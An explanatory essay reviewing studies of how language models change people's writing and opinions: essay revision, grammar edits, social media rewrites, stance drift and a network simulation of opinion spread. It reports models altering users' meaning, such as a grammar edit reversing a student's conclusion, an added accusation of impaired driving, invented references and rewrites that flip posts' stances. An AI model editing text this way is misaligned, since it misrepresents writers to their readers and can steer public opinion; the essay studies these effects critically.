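Newer and larger models may not be much more persuasive when they write single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that each increase in a model's size added less to its persuasiveness than the one before. In live conversation, however, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatting with a 2025 model raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chats included about 600 words from the chatbot, though,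 while the video lasted a minute at most.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which shares three authors with the British study, looked for the source of that advantage. In text conversations about UK policies, models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and typing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since had extra coaching.

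Persuasion seemed to depend on the number of checkable claims. Models made about 37 per conversation, or about 12 under the limits, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and people were poor at telling which claims were false. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

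The same mechanism could explain part of the British result. The model's paragraphs were meant to be about as long as the writers' own, yet readers found them much more informative, so they probably contained more claims. The writer had never made some of those claims and may not have been able to check them. Unlike a reader in an experiment, a councillor can look up a figure and write back to ask the passenger where it came from.

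## Essays rewritten or corrected by a model

The British writers seemed more extreme when a model wrote for them, but Abdulhai and colleagues report a trial in which American essay writers who relied heavily on a model were more likely to take no side. They also tested a use that sounds much safer, asking a model to correct an essay that someone has already written.

### Does money lead to happiness?

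The trial had 100 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, who each received $8 to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 27 let the model write a large part of the essay, and 28 used it for information or advice, or ignored it. The researchers separated these two groups with a cutoff of 40% of the text, using each person's own estimate and checking it against the chat transcript.

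The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result and reported struggling about as much as the people who wrote alone. The model may still have made writing easier for them. If the people who turned to it were those who expected to struggle, it may have brought their effort down to the average.

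The trial cannot show whether heavy use of the model made essays more neutral, because participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may be more likely both to let the model write the essay and to write a neutral one. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the National Literacy Trust, a British charity, in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Random assignment supports only a comparison of all 55 people who had the chat window with all 45 who did not. If the limited users wrote neutral essays as often as people who wrote alone, the increase across all 55 would be about a third, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The researchers asked about confidence in writing beforehand, so they could check whether the heavy users started out different.

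The measure of neutrality is also uncertain, because another model, GPT-4o, labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. "Money helps up to a point" is a definite answer to the question, but a model with only those three labels may well class it as neutral. The questionnaire did not record participants' own opinions before they wrote, so the trial can't show that the neutral essays misrepresented them.

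### Where the neutral essays came from

Abdulhai and colleagues published some of the essays with the conversations that produced them. One heavy user asked for ideas, then told the model to argue in the introduction that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness, so the essay's balanced position came at least partly from the user. Another heavy user never expressed a view, but asked for an objective opening, then a more subjective passage, then a conclusion. The resulting essay ends by calling the pursuit of happiness "a holistic journey".

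Both essays cite a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, and both wrongly report that it found income above about $75,000 a year does not improve life satisfaction. The study, "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being", found that it does. Participants could not check the claim because the rules barred them from using the internet, but someone writing to a newspaper might not check it either.

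Limited users' essays looked much like unaided ones on a map of embeddings, and these users felt about as creative and as true to their own voice as people who wrote alone. One asked the model how money leads to happiness and built an essay around several of the reasons it gave. Another pasted in a finished draft, which the model praised, and kept it unchanged. A third still counted as a limited user after adopting several of the model's sentences, including a new opening.

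Asking a model for information or criticism therefore seems to leave a writer's voice mostly intact. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because these writers also chose how to use the model. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the group includes some people who decided not to use it at all. Their essays would resemble unaided ones anyway.

### The same drafts revised by their authors and by models

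In the second experiment, models revised every draft, which removes the problem of choice. The drafts came from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), which collected essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, as if for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, smaller and cheaper models from three leading companies. Each model worked under five instructions.

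| Label | What the instruction asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

To measure change in meaning, the researchers computed an embedding for every draft and revision. They then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. An arrow from each draft to its revision shows how far and in which direction the essay moved.

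They measured change in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is a word's share of the draft, *q* its share of the revision and *m* the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

added up over all the words. It is zero when both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and it grows as they have fewer words in common.

Students' revisions moved their essays a short way across the map in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them a long way in the same direction, towards an area with no student essays. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3 for change in vocabulary. Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476 under the general instruction, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

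Abdulhai and colleagues treat the student's revision as the best guide to what the writer would have done with more time and effort. But the revision also reflects how much work the student was willing to put into a second draft. Someone who asks a model for help presumably wants more changes than they could make alone, so a large change is not harmful in itself.

One student's essay on self-driving cars opened with friends who had crashed into a tree on their way to a birthday party, weighed both sides, and ended up wary of the cars. In revising it, the student added a thesis that society should not popularise them. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported their "continued development and careful integration". The expert had presumably asked for a clearer position, and only the student knew which position that should be.

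GPT-5 mini also added "impaired driving judgment" as a partial cause of the crash. The student had not said what caused it, and had mentioned alcohol only as something that can affect drivers. In a real newspaper, the added claim would be an accusation against the student's friends.

### "Minimal" edits and grammar edits

The instruction that Abdulhai and colleagues present as a request for minimal edits asked for a rewrite of similar length, not for few changes. Vocabulary change under it averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 across the three models, and Haiku replaced more words than it had under the general instruction. The essays' meaning also shifted a great deal, which the paper stresses, but this is weak evidence of what happens when people ask a model for only small changes.

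The grammar instruction is a fairer test, and its results depend heavily on whether the model also saw the expert's comments. On a map made with Google's embedding program, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. Removing the comments therefore cut the movement by about two-thirds. On a map from the MiniLM program, grammar edits without comments moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05, while "minimal" edits without comments moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for corrected grammar is closest to the grammar condition without comments, which changed the essays least.

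Even so, these grammar edits often changed more than grammar. One student wrote that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance to society than a help. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added "likely" and "in the near term", which made the student's firm opposition sound cautious.

Researchers who build grammar correctors know this problem as overcorrection. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the task is to correct only what is clearly wrong, without making the text more fluent. Standard tests on learners' writing penalise a wrong change more than a missed error. The usual score combines precision *P*, the share of a system's changes that are right, with recall *R*, the share of errors it corrects:

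*F* = 1.25 *PR* / (0.25 *P* + *R*)

A cautious system that corrects only half the errors, but whose changes are right 90% of the time, scores 0.78, while a system with those two figures reversed scores 0.55.

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports that models given a simple request to correct grammar routinely mix necessary fixes with optional improvements to fluency. The strict prompt in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) instead forbids paraphrase, asks for the smallest edit that fixes each error, and tells the model to return correct sentences unchanged. Running that prompt on the 86 student essays would show how much of the shift depends on how the request is worded.

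### A correct sentence with the opposite meaning

The passage in which Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim had no grammatical errors, so Haiku should have made no changes, but it made four.

| The student's text | Haiku's grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The transition would cause "lingering tension" | The tension would "last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a new claim about costs |
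| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes the doubt |
| The sentence ends there | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Turns opposition into a question of timing |

The first and last changes may come from the expert's comments, for example if the expert asked how long the tension would last. The second is a mistake. The student's sentence means that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, but Haiku's means that the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits. Both can be true only if the two are equal. Haiku seems to have replaced the informal words "perks" and "cons" with more formal ones in the wrong order.

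The mistake is easy to miss because all the expected words are there. Someone who knows that the essay opposes self-driving cars sees "drawbacks", "do not outweigh" and "not ready", and fills in the intended meaning. The psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich described a similar illusion in 1979, using the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it as a warning to treat every head injury, but it literally means that one can ignore any head injury, however trivial. A smooth sentence also gives readers no reason to slow down, which makes a rewrite even harder for less fluent writers to check.

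The researchers' measures would also miss a reversed claim. "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and "the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" contain exactly the same words, so the vocabulary measure would score them the same, and embeddings are also poor at catching a reversed stance. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give only examples, without a count. Three models' grammar edits of 86 essays make 258 texts, few enough for people to read and count the reversals.

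### Fewer pronouns and a more impersonal argument

Given the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. In the money trial, heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as unaided ones. These counts include "it" and "they" as well as "I", so they are only a rough measure of how personal a text is. But GPT-4o's classification of the arguments also suggests that heavy users' essays were less personal. They relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than the essays of people who wrote alone.

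The models sometimes kept the personal material. The birthday crash survived in all five of GPT-5 mini's versions of that essay. When the models expanded a different essay, which doubted whether self-driving cars were feasible, Haiku kept the student's "I", while Gemini wrote "This essay argues". Informal humour disappeared most reliably from the published examples. One student began by saying that not having to pay attention at the wheel is "cool" but dying because of a computer's mistake is not. The grammar edit changed "cool" to "sounds appealing". Gemini cut a reference to *Back to the Future* from another essay.

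Citing experts and statistics can strengthen an argument, especially if the writer knew of none. But a model has no information about what the quarry road is like at night, so the evidence it adds can only be general.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for similar changes in professional writing. They took about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that each had one review written by a person and one that a detector attributed to a model, and had a model label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Unclear writing made up 4.6% of the possible weakness labels in people's reviews and 1.9% in the models'. The models' reviews commented more on reproducibility and on whether a method would work at a larger scale. Their scores averaged 4.43, against 4.13 for people's reviews of the same papers, a gap of 0.3 points that Abdulhai and colleagues call a full point in their abstract. Reviewers who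 have a model write their reviews may also differ from those who don't, so the model may not be responsible for the whole difference.

### Shorter texts with higher scores

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a much more favourable verdict on rewritten arguments, based partly on the same student essays. They asked models to improve essays and very short arguments, and compared the results with the originals on 57 automatic measures. They left out two models whose output was barely legible. The best of the remaining four was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

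The models usually shortened the longer texts, by about 5% to 37% on average, and lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. This helps explain why the Change.org tool, which started from a brief description, made petitions longer. The bus comment is shorter than the average short argument in the study, so a model asked to improve it would probably lengthen it.

In the self-driving essays, Llama merged sentences five to eight times per essay and rarely added new ones. It used longer words, and the texts became harder to read. Scores for coherence and persuasiveness rose on nearly every collection of texts.

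Those scores came from language models told to act as a strict writing lecturer and give marks from 1 to 5. Models' marks for models' prose are weak evidence that readers would find a text more persuasive. Huber and Niklaus therefore also compared originals and rewrites themselves, without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed on about 66% of the texts. Two people who each picked the rewrite 79% of the time at random would agree on about 67% (0.79² + 0.21²). So although both usually preferred the rewrites, they agreed no more than chance would predict about which rewrites were better than their originals.

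Huber and Niklaus also conclude that the texts' meaning did not change, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. They measured tone, coherence and the structure of the argument, but not stance. They also read ten texts from each collection and found that Llama kept most of the existing content and rarely repaired weak reasoning. For instance, it left in a puzzling claim about a self-driving car going down a flight of stairs. But it also invented references in some texts, which would be a serious change to the content of a letter to a council. The different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Llama's prompt included three examples of sentence-by-sentence revision, which probably encouraged smaller changes.

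### Neutral or more extreme

The findings of the money trial and the British study seem to conflict on whether models push people towards the middle or the extremes, but the two studies used models for different tasks and had different ways of judging the results.

| | Money trial | British study |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Whatever the user typed, sometimes only the question | The writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph |
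| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o |
| Who judged the stance | GPT-4o, with three labels | Human readers, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Result | More neutral essays | Writers seemed 4.3 points more extreme |

The most important difference is probably what the model received, which would make the two results compatible. A model given only a question can survey both sides, while a model given the writer's side can argue for it and tends to leave out the writer's reservations.

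A third experiment tested the second half of this explanation directly. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had nine models write arguments about 112 debate propositions, each from one of five stances ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In a separate call, the same model was given only the proposition and the argument, and picked the stance the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance and proposition.

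With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, "agree strongly" came back unchanged 99.6% of the time and "disagree strongly" 98.2%, but moderate stances mostly came back as extreme ones, with "agree" unchanged only 14.7% of the time and "disagree" 13.6%. "Neutral" came back unchanged 70.3% of the time. The five figures average 59.3%, and none of the nine models exceeded 70% with ordinary prompts. GPT-5.4 reached 77.5% when the researchers told it to check its work against the stance and let it reason for longer, but its most common error was still turning moderate stances into extreme ones.

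Models differed a good deal. Llama 4 Maverick preserved "disagree" 64.2% of the time, more often than it preserved "disagree strongly". Gemma-3n, a small Google model, preserved "neutral" 92% of the time. Any finding about which way AI pushes opinions therefore depends partly on the model.

Because the same model wrote and read each argument, the figures combine errors in writing with errors in reading. When Liu and colleagues had people read the arguments on one proposition, the results suggested that both writing and reading contribute to the errors. The same concern applies to the money trial, where one model helped write the essays and another judged them.

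A model is most likely to distort a moderate stance with a reservation, like the bus passenger's. If it knows only the topic, it may write about the pros and cons of evening services, and if it knows the passenger is opposed, it may write a demand to keep the 14 bus. To test this explanation, researchers could ask one group of people for their opinions, give a model only the question for half of them and their stance for the rest, and have the same human readers rate all the texts.

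### More emotional words in calmer texts

The findings on emotion also conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions changed little. Huber and Niklaus found that rewriting moved the tone slightly towards neutral. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study thought writers who had a model's help were more hopeful and less angry.

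Each study measured something different. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a dictionary that links English words to emotions. The count ignores how calmly a word is used, so a dry sentence about the hazards and benefits of a technology can score as highly emotional, and the models' essays were full of such sentences. Huber and Niklaus measured the balance between positive and negative tone, which can stay nearly the same when both kinds of word increase. For example, if a rewrite raises an essay's positive words from 20 to 29 and its negative words from 12 to 16, the number of emotional words rises by 41%, but the positive share only goes from 63% to 64%. Only the British study asked people what emotions they saw in the writer, so it is the best guide of the three to how a council would read an angry letter.

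The task matters too, as it does for stance. Models also tend to dampen emotion in social media posts, but the instructions for posts can be much stricter. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, the models had to keep each post to two or three sentences and preserve the user's voice.

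## Social media posts on contested topics

Röttger and colleagues designed their study so that a model's lean on particular topics would largely cancel out. On social media that lean matters, because thousands of people may post about the same topic and use the same button to improve their posts. LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years, then replaced it with a proofreader in 2026. If every rewrite moves a post slightly towards the same side, readers will misjudge what others think, even if each author is happy with their own post.

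Stratis Tsirtsis, Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues tested nine models for such a lean in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. Eight are open models that anyone can download, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Scoring a post from 0 to 1

The models improved real posts from Twitter (now X) about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also turned single sentences from websites into posts about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The researchers told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning", then made short requests such as "Improve the following post". Each model rewrote each text 15 times.

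The original texts came with a label, for or against. To turn stance into a number, Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the texts labelled "in favour" on a topic, and did the same for those labelled "against". A text's score depends on which average it lies closer to. If *s* is its similarity to the supporting average and *a* its similarity to the opposing one, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *a*)/*T*))

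where *T* sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference. With *s* = 0.80, *a* = 0.75 and *T* = 0.05, the score is 0.73. A score of 0 means against and 1 means in favour. Five embedding programs each gave a score, and the researchers averaged them, giving more weight to the more accurate programs.

Embeddings often miss a reversal of stance, but the researchers instructed these programs to look for it and tuned the scoring on labelled examples. The programs identified the correct side for 87% of the Twitter posts, but for only 82% of those about feminism.

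The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the score of the original. In a post tagged #feminist, one user wrote that wanting to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly". The post scored 0.704, and a Llama model's rewrite, which described the user as "proud to stand up" and "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so the rewrite's bias was +0.261.

That example also shows a weakness of the measure. The score is the programs' confidence that a text is in favour, so it can rise when a post becomes clearer, even if its stance has not hardened. The averages are more reliable than single cases because the researchers drew equal numbers of posts for and against. Greater clarity would raise the scores of supporting posts and lower those of opposing posts, so the effects would roughly cancel.

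### Which way the rewrites leaned

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, moved posts towards support on every Twitter topic except atheism. The other models mostly moved posts the same way, though a few shifts were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers' own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, legal marijuana and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

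These averages leave out every rewrite that took the opposite side from the original, because the researchers thought a user would be unlikely to publish one. That assumes the user notices the change, which is least likely for less fluent writers. The excluded rewrites were also common in the researchers' counts for two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma: against became for | Gemma: for became against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against became for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for became against |
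|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma. Its reversals on feminism, gun control and the death penalty were less lopsided but still went mostly the same way as Gemma's. Some of these reversals may be scoring mistakes. Random mistakes would flip posts in both directions about equally, so they can't explain 60.8% against 0.4%, but a systematic mistake could. Many of the tweets against feminism are probably rude, and the scoring programs learned what "against" looks like from them, so they might classify a polite objection as support. Having people read a few hundred rewrites would settle this, and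 Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants in future work.

Some of the published reversals are clearly real. In two of them, a model turned a mocking post into a sincere one. One user responded to a United Nations post about cracking ice with a mocking "SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral, an open model, returned a post with the line "our climate's under pressure" and the hashtag #ClimateAction. Another user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. A Qwen model turned this into a question about whether people were ready to "embrace the power of experience".

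I suspect politeness explains a good part of the lean. Gemma moved posts towards support for both Clinton and Trump, as one would expect if it removes insults, because a tweet against a politician often contains little else. A preference for the left or the right would not easily explain both shifts. Politeness can't explain the lean on gun control, where the original posts were arguments rather than insults. Those requests named the topic but not the user's side, so a model had to infer the side from one sentence, and its own lean may have influenced its guess.

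The researchers tested for that kind of lean by asking each model to write a statement on each topic and scoring its stance. Across the 30 pairs of model and topic (five models, six topics), the stance of the statements correlated with the bias in the rewrites at *r* = .41, so a model's stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in its bias (*r*² = .17). The models lean alike, so the pairs are not independent, but even if they were, the plausible range for the correlation would be about .06 to .67.

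Atheism was an exception. When asked about it directly, the models wrote favourably, but when they improved posts they tended to push them against it. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will change the opinion in someone else's post. Politeness could explain this too. The published posts in favour of atheism are mostly jabs at Christianity, such as a claim that Jesus "wasn't real", which Gemma rewrote as a tribute to his story. A model that writes respectfully about whichever group is being discussed would write favourably about atheism when asked about it, but push these posts against it.

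Still, a model's political lean affects its edits. When the researchers began Gemma's instructions with a line such as "You lean conservative", its bias in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger versions of the line reversed it. Changing the line from strongly conservative to strongly liberal increased Gemma's bias towards Clinton and reduced its bias towards Trump.

### Posts that lose their anger

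Research on emotion gives the politeness explanation some support. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi and colleagues had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the emotional tone of the two versions. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, whichever model rephrased them and even when it was asked to preserve the sentiment. The same happened with Amazon reviews. Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that negative tweets moved further towards neutral than positive ones, so the tweets became more positive overall as well as less emotional.

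Wang, Eshghi and colleagues repeated earlier studies of public feeling about climate change using the rephrased tweets and got notably different results. This matters to anyone who reads posts in bulk to gauge opinion.

The study measured tone with VADER, a program that adds up scores for the emotional words in a text and adjusts them for things like capital letters and exclamation marks. A rephrased tweet can therefore score as calmer just because it has fewer capitals or exclamation marks. The calmer score may be fair, since people do read capitals as anger, but no human readers judged these tweets.

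Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, looked more closely at which social signals survive polishing. They asked four small open models to polish messages for sending without changing their meaning. Programs trained on human labels then estimated how hostile, polite, sad or emotional each writer was, from both the original and the polished text. The researchers checked how closely the ranking of writers based on the polished text matched the ranking based on the originals.

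Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the words. It kept only 42% of the signal for hostility and 67% for politeness, but 93% for the intensity of emotion and about 100% for whether the message was positive or negative. This and the *PNAS Nexus* result can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose three posts score −0.8, −0.4 and 0.6 for sentiment, and polishing halves every score. All three are now calmer, as Wang, Eshghi and colleagues found, but their order is the same and none has switched between positive and negative. Chen and Chen's 93% for intensity depends on how the messages rank, and their figure for sentiment depends on which class each message falls into, so neither would drop.

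A program can estimate the original sentiment of rephrased posts if rephrasing preserves their order from most negative to most positive. One of the remedies in the *PNAS Nexus* study is a program of this kind, and it worked well. Rephrasing doesn't preserve the order of posts by hostility. A comment that "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which a mild person might have written. Retraining the program that detects hostility, using polished messages, recovered only 39% of the lost signal.

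Polishing messages with a language model helps people whose blunt English makes them sound ruder than they are, but it also hides people who really are abusive. In a simulation where half of all senders polished their messages this way, a ranking by hostility caught 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who used a model.

Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the words and kept at least 94% of every social signal. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words and kept at least 89%, so rewording alone does not explain the loss of these signals. Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, and these carried much of the hostility.

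### How one shift could spread through a network

A lean of a few hundredths in one post looks harmless. Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out how it could grow if people read one another's reworded posts and adjusted their own views. They built on a 1990 model of social influence by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. In that model each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step it becomes a weighted mix of the view they started with and the views their neighbours express:

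next opinion = *λ* × own starting view + (1 − *λ*) × average of the neighbours' views as posted

The weight *λ* measures stubbornness. Someone with *λ* = 1 never moves. The average can give some neighbours more influence than others.

The new part is the phrase "as posted". An AI system rewords each post before anyone reads it, which turns an opinion *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

Here *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is the opinion that the system leaves unchanged, and *m* is the fraction of the writer's own view that survives. If *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.7, the opinion in each post moves a tenth of the way from the writer's view towards 0.7.

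Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their starting view a weight of 0.2. Without the AI, their views would never change. With it, the first posts appear at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02. Readers then mix that with their starting view to reach 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516, and write their next posts from there.

| Step | Opinion people hold | Opinion in their posts |
|---|---|---|
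| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Settled | 0.557 | 0.571 |

Opinion settles 0.057 above where it started, nearly three times the shift from a single rewrite. The posts end up at 0.571, so someone who judged public opinion by the posts would still overestimate how far it had moved.

Opinions stop there because people's starting views keep pulling them back. Putting *f* into the first equation gives each person three influences: their starting view with a weight of 0.2, their neighbours' real opinions with a weight of 0.72, and the number 0.7 with a weight of 0.08. The researchers describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. Since everyone in the example holds the same view, neighbours don't shift each other's opinions, and the result is an average of the starting view, 0.5, and the AI's opinion, 0.7, weighted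 0.2 to 0.08.

In general, if everyone is equally stubborn and nobody has more influence than anyone else, the settled shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. It would fall below 1, to about 0.63, if people gave their starting view a weight of 0.6. The average would then settle only 0.0125 higher, less than the shift in a single post. With *m* at 0.9, the bias grows only when *λ* is below about 0.47, so whether it grows depends on how stubborn people are.

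The researchers then ran the process on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million links. They replaced the straight-line *f* with curves fitted to Gemma's actual rewrites on each topic, and had only some users' posts reworded. On abortion, where they set the starting average slightly against, the average became more favourable as more users adopted the tool. In the most extreme combination of settings, with 60% of users adopting it, the final shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the straight-line version, a multiplier that large requires people to give their starting view a weight of about 0.1 or less.

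### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation shows how a bias would spread if people averaged the opinions they read, but it doesn't test whether they do. Because the spread follows directly from that assumption, a larger network or more runs would not make the conclusion more certain. Other researchers have found that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule predicts discussions in small groups fairly well, but those discussions differ greatly from a feed in which people skip most posts and argue with the ones they read. Some competing models assume that people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them, in which case a bias might spread much less.

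The model also assumes that the AI's rewording pulls in the same direction at every step, that readers take each post at face value, that adopters use the tool every time, and that nobody hears the news or talks to anyone offline. It leaves out any effect of the rewritten post on its author's own opinion, an effect that might make the shift larger. In a variant where people with strong views used the tool less, the average opinion moved further towards the AI's side.

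I most doubt the simulation's input, because it treats the programs' confidence that a post is in favour as the opinion a reader would absorb. If readers can tell the writer's real view despite a cheerful rewrite, or if some of the measured lean is the politeness described above, the real starting shift is smaller than the simulated one. The simulations also used Gemma, which reversed many more posts than GPT-5.6 Luna did, so opinion would probably move less on a platform with a better model.

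A platform could test whether an AI writing button changes its members' opinions by giving the button to a random selection of communities, leaving the others without it, and surveying members in both groups some months later. LinkedIn could have done this at any time in the two years it had the feature.

### One instruction to Grok

The lean can come from something other than the model's training. On X, readers can press a button called "Explain this post" to get three short points of context on someone else's post from Grok, the platform's AI model. The post's author has no control over what Grok adds. X has published the instructions that Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and test it on 78 old posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times, which gave 1,170 points of context, and GPT-5.4 classified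 each point as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated measurements of the same posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

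They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap, about 20 points, came from a guideline calling for "truthful and based insights" and for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) Without that guideline, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

Seventy-eight posts from 2016 on a single topic are a narrow basis for judging the whole feature, and another company's model did the sorting. The comparison between guidelines is more reliable because only the instruction changed, while the posts, the model and the sorting stayed the same. Users who pressed the button would not have seen the guideline, which doesn't mention abortion.

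## Suggestions offered while a person writes

The simulated network did not account for the possibility that a writer's own opinion changes when a model supplies some of the words. This seems most likely when the model offers wording while the person is still writing. In tests of such assistants, polite rewordings in arguments about gun laws did not shift participants' views of the laws, but suggestions that leaned to one side changed what writers thought about the death penalty and other issues.

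### Polite rewordings in arguments about guns

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans for online chats about gun laws (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). Each pair had one person who wanted stricter laws and one who did not. In some of the chats, chosen at random, one of the two had a GPT-3 assistant.

At every other turn, the assistant waited until the person had typed a message, then held it back and showed three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. If someone typed "Background checks only punish honest people" (an invented example), the restating version might be "You want to keep guns away from dangerous people, but I think background checks mostly punish honest ones." The writer could send a rewording, edit it or send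 the original. The researchers intended each chat to last until the writer had seen four sets of rewordings.

Writers accepted a suggested rewording about two-thirds of the time. Argyle and colleagues count 1,798 acceptances out of 2,742, but they also say that rewordings replaced 899 messages, exactly half of 1,798. Their group sizes imply that writers saw only about 1,300 sets of suggestions, so 1,798 and 2,742 are probably both double counts, which would not affect the share.

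The partners, who saw only the messages that writers chose to send, rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than in chats without the assistant, on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood". They also became more willing to respect opponents and let them put their case, by 2.5 points overall and about 6 points in chats that ran to full length. The people who had the assistant did not rate the conversation more highly, presumably because only their partners received the extra courtesy, but their respect for opponents rose nearly as much as their partners' did.

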